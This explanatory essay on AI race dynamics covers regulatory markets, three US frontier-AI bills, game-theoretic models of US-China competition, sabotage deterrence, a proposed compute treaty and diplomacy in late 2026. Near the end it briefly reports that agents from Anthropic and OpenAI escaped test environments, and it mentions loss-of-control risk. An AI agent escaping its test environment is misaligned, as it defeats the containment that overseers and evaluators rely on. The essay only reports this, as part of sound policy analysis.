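An outside auditor makes a company safer only if the auditor looks hard for problems. Under the accord, each company finds its own auditor, and a company in a hurry may prefer a lenient one.

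In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) study an alternative called a regulatory market. The government sets safety targets, and AI companies must hire private regulators to show that they meet those targets. Competition among the regulators should encourage them to invent better tests, but whether it does depends on how the government pays them.

The obvious way to pay a regulator is a bounty for each unsafe company it catches. In a simplified example with invented numbers, good tests cost a regulator 2 and catch nearly every unsafe company, while cheap tests cost nothing and catch 20%. Companies learn which tests their regulator uses, and they are careful if the tests are good and careless if the tests are cheap. The table compares a bounty of 5 with a fixed payment of 5, which the regulator receives unless the government finds that it missed an unsafe company.

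| How the government pays | Regulator's profit with good tests | Regulator's profit with cheap tests |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty for each unsafe company caught | −2 | 1 |
| Fee, withheld if the regulator missed an unsafe company | 3 | 1 |

In Bova, Di Stefano and Han's model, regulators copy whatever earns the most, so paying them a bounty for catching careless companies discourages them from investing in better tests. A regulator that uses good tests loses money because the companies it oversees behave well and it has nobody to catch. One that uses cheap tests sees plenty of carelessness and occasionally earns a bounty. Bova, Di Stefano and Han instead recommend a "vigilant incentive", which rewards a regulator for preventing carelessness as well as for finding it.

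This method requires the government to discover the failures that regulators miss, and the figures in the table assume that it always does. If it discovers only half of them, cheap tests also earn 3, and regulators have no reason to pay for good ones. The government can learn about ordinary faults from accidents and complaints, but waiting for a loss of control to occur could be too late, so it would need to test the regulators in advance. It could, for example, give them models with deliberately hidden flaws and withhold payment from those that failed to find them.

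### The proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones. If enacted, they would cover every developer that fits their definitions, including companies that never signed the accord. They differ in how much they would slow AI development.

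| Proposal | Main additions | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | Slows a developer only if the government blocks its model |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Can delay releases, but not necessarily research inside the company |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for a model's unintended actions against other people | Lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow |

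Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) mainly raises the chance of finding a dangerous model. Restrepo wrote in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (July 2026) that it could become the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI. Trahan has since revised the bill. Without binding standards, a developer may not know in advance how careful it has to be, and the threat of having a model blocked may affect its pace less.

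Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act could also reduce the incentive to race. If a developer rushes a model and fails the review, a slower rival that passes may reach customers first, so a head start is worth less. The effect depends on how strict the reviewers are. If nearly every model passes, the first developer to finish will still usually be the first to sell.

Requiring approval before release also does not address dangers that arise earlier, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. If the law covered only releases, a developer could still use an unreleased model to speed up work on the next one.

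The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Gan's common rule because the government could limit the growth of capabilities for all the developers it covers. Its evaluators could help detect a company that secretly broke the limit. Its liability rule would make developers pay for more of the harm they cause others, at least when they could afford to. However, the proposal does not guarantee that the government would use its power to limit the growth of capabilities. Most of the measures would also take 18 months to start, as long as the entire takeoff period in Gan's race.

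None of the three was law in early December, and the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft with one Republican supporter. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it. They will also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and Trump has said that AI companies should police themselves. Even then, an American speed limit would not by itself slow developers in China.

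## What changes when states are the competitors?

A government can fine a company that breaks a limit on the speed of AI development, but no higher authority can fine the United States or China. A limit on both countries will last only if each would rather keep it than break it, or if each can punish the other for cheating.

States may also have more to lose than companies by coming second. A company may lose its market, while a government may fear that its rival could defeat it in war or dictate to it. Governments can also hold a rival back in ways that companies can't lawfully do, for example by blocking its supply of chips.

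Each government also regulates its own companies, so it can end the race among domestic developers even if foreign developers keep racing. But it may choose not to if it thinks a strict rule would help the other country.

### RAND's two-country race

Abraham and colleagues at RAND model two countries that each choose whether to keep a baseline pace or speed up and neglect risk. Exactly one country develops AGI. Being first is worth *A* and second is worth *B*. At equal speeds, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one speeds up, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either speeds up, both lose *c* because of the added danger.

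Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 25%.

| What the countries do | Payoffs if the danger costs 1 | Payoffs if the danger costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the baseline pace | 6 each | 6 each |
| Only one speeds up | 7 for the faster, 3 for the slower | 5 for the faster, 1 for the slower |
| Both speed up | 5 each | 3 each |

If the cost is below (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which is 2 here, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. This is the case at a cost of 1. If the cost is higher than 2, for example 3, they are in an assurance game. Even an enormous cost wouldn't rule out a race, because once one country speeds up, the other bears the whole cost whether or not it speeds up too.

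The model's assumption of a single winner makes the race fiercer. If the loser could copy AGI within months, being second might be worth 8 instead of 2. The boundary would then fall from 2 to 0.5, so a loss of 1 from the danger would be enough to make joint restraint stable. The model also assumes that AGI always arrives, so it can be used to compare careful and hasty development but not to assess a ban.

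In a second version, the countries choose again in every round, and AGI may arrive in any of them. If one country speeds up, the other does the same from the next round on, so breaking away improves a country's odds only if AGI arrives in that one round. Leaving aside what the countries earn along the way, joint restraint is stable if the cost *c* is larger than the boundary multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives in the round. That chance must be below 50% if the cost is 1, and below 5% if the cost is 0.1. The model keeps this chance constant, but if it rose over time, an agreement that held at first could collapse as AGI came close.

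### A danger that doesn't deter

Investors usually benefit from waiting when an outcome is very uncertain. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) asks why the United States and China are speeding up instead. In the model, the first state to deploy AGI gets nearly all of the value, but a disaster hurts both states equally.

Suppose a working AGI is worth 100 to the state that deploys it first and costs 10 to deploy, and there is a 20% chance of a disaster in which each state loses 1,000. The state that deploys first expects 80 − 200 − 10, or −130. The other expects −200. If neither deployed, each would get zero, which is better for both. But a state that expects its rival to deploy immediately would rather deploy first and expect −130 than let its rival go first and expect −200.

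If the disaster is ten times as bad, the payoffs become −1,930 and −2,000. Deploying first is still better by 70, because the danger appears in both payoffs and cancels out. Tan calls the cases where states deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". In the first example, it covers AGI values between 12.5 and 262.5.

Tan concludes that a smaller disaster would not stop the race just by convincing everyone of the danger. It could even speed up the race if each state thinks its own AGI is safer than its rival's. Suppose each believes that its rival's AGI has a 30% chance of causing a disaster and its own has a 20% chance. Deploying first is then better by 170 if the harm from a disaster is 1,000, and by 1,070 if the harm is 10,000.

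But the danger cancels out only if the rival is certain to deploy. If the rival might hold off, a state in the original example should wait as long as it puts the chance of the rival deploying below 65%. If the disaster is ten times as bad, that threshold rises to 96.5%. Greater danger therefore does deter a state that thinks its rival might hold off. Tan's result applies once the state is certain that its rival will deploy, much like the case in RAND's model where one country has already sped up.

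Roussel and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. If a catastrophe is severe enough, each state prefers to pause even if the other races. This is possible because, in their model, a state that pauses can still win, and its AI would then be safe. A state observing a real moratorium could not win while it lasted, so the result fits a slower, safer project better than a complete stop.

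They also find that states are more willing to pause when they are unsure whether superintelligence is possible, which is a reason to negotiate early. They say fear of losing control is growing, and cite as evidence a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But their model depends on what governments believe, and a public poll is only indirect evidence of that.

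Tan suggests changing the payoffs. In the first example, an extra penalty of 350 for whichever state caused a disaster would cancel the advantage of deploying first. So would giving the loser about 44% of AGI's benefits. Both remedies are harder to apply to states than to companies, because no court could force a state to accept the penalty or share the benefits.

### When the side behind gambles

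Each state in *Safety Not Guaranteed* can wait while it learns more about a technology, deploy a version it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The most powerful version is more likely to win the race, but it is also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a state that is behind has a 20% chance of winning if it waits. If it gambles on the powerful version, it has a 40% chance of winning, a 30% chance of losing and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The gamble is worthwhile if losing is more than 60% as bad as a disaster. But if the state were so far behind that it had a 10% chance of winning either way, gambling would only turn some defeats into disasters.

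The trailing state is most dangerous when it is hostile and nearly able to win. If it catches up, it has less reason to take risks, so a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. By contrast, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where teams can't wait and learn, close races are more dangerous than uneven ones if both sides' capabilities are known. For a government considering export controls, the worst result might be keeping a hostile rival just behind.

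Making the technology safer can also increase the overall risk of disaster. In one of the paper's calculations, losing is 30% as bad as a disaster. Both states always use the most powerful version if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17% per use. If the chance is slightly higher, the state that is behind may hold back. A small safety improvement that brought the risk per use below 17% could therefore make a disaster more likely over the whole race.

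### Three routes to restraint

States could trade technology for restraint, threaten to sabotage each other's projects or sign a treaty with inspections. These approaches require different information.

| Approach | What states must observe | Response to a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Technology in return for restraint | Whether the leader shares its discoveries, and whether the other side has restarted large-scale research | Both sides race again |
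| Threat of sabotage | Where the rival's projects are, how advanced they are and how to damage them | Sabotage, then open attack |
| Verified treaty | Where AI chips are, what they are computing and what leading researchers are working on | Sanctions, then action to disrupt the project |

**Sharing technology.** *The IAEA Solution* takes its name from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology while a treaty bars most of them from building nuclear weapons. In the paper's model, the leader gives the other side an older discovery whenever it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays constant. In return, the other side stops its research towards transformative AI. Both benefit from fewer accidents, because only one of them is trying out new technology.

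Sharing knowledge would work better than paying the rival to stop racing, because it keeps the rival close enough to credibly threaten to resume. A leader that paid in instalments would stop once it was too far ahead to catch, and a rival that had received a lump sum could resume racing.

In one of the paper's calculations, the bargain works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. The trailing state would rather race if the gap is one, and the leader would rather race if it is three or more. If ordinary AI progress is worth less than in that calculation, a state that is far enough behind may drop out without being offered anything.

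About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. The paper attributes that partly to this kind of bargain and partly to protection by nuclear-armed allies.

The nuclear comparison is weakest where civilian and military uses overlap. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI lies in an arms-control "dead zone". Its civilian and military uses are often identical, so inspectors would have to look deep into military and economic secrets. A better general-purpose model could also help a state with the research it had promised to give up. Vaynman and Volpe propose instead that leading states and companies form a cartel that keeps military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example through separate hardware.

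The bargain also requires the state that is behind to let its rival reach transformative AI first, which is the outcome it joined the race to prevent.

**Threatening sabotage.** In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a deterrent they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state came close to superintelligence, its rival could damage the project through covert sabotage or cyberattacks, with physical attacks as a last resort. If both states expect this, neither gains much by trying to build it. Hendrycks et al. present this as a situation that may soon exist, and deny that they are advocating attacks.

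Sabotage would avoid one of Tan's objections to deterrence because it would happen before a state finished building its AGI. Tan argues that nobody could retaliate against a state that already had a working AGI.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites precedents for sabotage such as the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's. It adds that stability would require each side to see enough of the other's work and be able to damage it. The precedents don't show that such a balance would last, because in neither case could both sides damage each other's projects.

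Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that developers may learn to protect their projects against cyberattacks and covert sabotage. Deterrence would then depend on the threat of missile strikes, which would make it dangerously unstable. Rivals may also not believe the threat. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that neither China nor the United States is likely to attack a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless, though either might take that risk if explosive growth in AI capabilities were clearly under way. If so, the threat would become credible only when little time was left to act on it.

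**A verified treaty.** The most detailed plan is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods. Under the plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halted progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing AI.

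The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The upper limit is strict, because DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, used about four times as much. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would start with physical access to the chips, and intelligence agencies would search for hidden ones.

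The treaty would also restrict research, because better methods let developers build the same AI with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed falls by two-thirds every year. In a little over four years at that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²², and nobody would need permission to train it. States would therefore have to watch researchers as well as chips, through interviews, whistleblowers and spying. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

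A government that could monitor all of this could also abuse that power. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would be a greater threat to freedom. They also admit that a country could openly quit the treaty and use its existing chips to race, leaving others little time to respond. Destroying the chips would give more warning, but people would lose the AI services that run on them.

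Tan's model raises a related problem. Reliable monitoring calms a race while both sides are far from AGI, since each can see that it has time. Near the end of the race, a state might learn from the same monitoring that it is about to lose, and so deploy an unsafe system first. A treaty that stops development early avoids this better than one that only tracks progress.

### Competition between regulators

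Governments may also weaken their rules because they fear that developers will leave or fall behind. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the argument that a country should give up safety rules to gain a technological lead, which would make it secure. The American Enterprise Institute, quoted by Roussel and colleagues, similarly warned that a moratorium by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

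Whether a strict rule drives developers away depends partly on what it covers. A company can avoid a rule on training by training its models in another country, but a rule on sales applies wherever the models were trained. If a company earns $100 million a year in a market and would spend $30 million to comply with the rules there, it does better to comply than to leave.

A large market can set the standard for other countries, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the "Brussels effect". If it would cost a company $40 million to maintain a separate version for a strict market, but only $20 million to apply that market's rules everywhere, the company will apply them everywhere. This is most likely for rules about how developers train and test a model, because they usually sell the same model in many countries. It is less likely for rules about features or filters, which developers can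 more easily change for one market.

The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models sold in the EU, wherever developers train them. According to The Next Web, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code for complying with the Act. Meta refused to sign but stayed in Europe.

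The fear of falling behind has affected Europe too. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses by up to 16 months, partly to help European companies compete.

The Act may also leave much of the race unregulated. Reuters reported in December 2026 that the Commission planned to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI over their agents' escapes from test environments, but some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, Europe can control what companies sell there but not how fast they develop models in California.

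American states have so far copied one another's rules more than they have undercut them. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York adopted a similar law that December. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still have their headquarters in California. But their staying is weak evidence about how developers would respond to a limit on the speed of development, because publishing a plan is a much smaller burden than delaying a model.

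### The diplomatic position in late 2026

American policy towards China is inconsistent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and reports that the administration cites foreign competition as a reason not to regulate. Yet the administration loosened its export controls and allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government focused only on winning would be unlikely to let its rival buy such capable chips.

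The same paper gives two reasons to doubt that China is racing to superintelligence: there is no sign of the secrecy that marked the nuclear arms race, and the Chinese government has not publicly stated such an aim. Chinese companies have been less restrained. Roussel and colleagues note that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a path to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment.

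In November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for every stage of an AI system's life, according to the news site ifeng. The same month, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the warning the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

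Such statements could build the confidence that an assurance game requires. But a state that wanted to keep going while its rival slowed down would have reason to make the same statements. Giving inspectors access would be much better evidence.

Britain is trying to bring the United States and China into a wider agreement. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes both countries, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, but none of these limits the speed of development. The independent checks could build confidence if rivals trusted the checkers.

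### Can the leader afford to pause?

Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, one of China's largest for AI, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. The comparison covers only two sites, but it suggests that China's leading developers have much less computing power than their American rivals.

On one reading, the gap would let the leader pause without losing much ground. Under Gan's rule, quadrupling research compute doubles the pace, so a project with 7% of its rival's compute moves at about 26% of its rival's pace. If the leader paused for a year, the other project would gain only about as much ground as the leader normally covers in three months. The leader would still have its chips afterwards and could pull ahead again.

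On the other reading, a pause would waste a lead that may not last. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Followers can copy published methods and learn from the leader's models, so they may advance faster than their computing power would lead one to expect. Chinese chips are also improving. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for one of its models.

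These readings are partly about different kinds of lead. A pause in training uses up America's lead in models but not its lead in chips, as long as the country keeps building data centres and limits chip exports. Selling advanced chips to China shrinks the chip lead, so a later pause would set America back further.

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to race first and then use part of its lead for alignment work during the most dangerous period. That plan requires a government willing to slow down just when AI is becoming most powerful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* expresses doubt that the Trump administration would be willing, and says the administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned.
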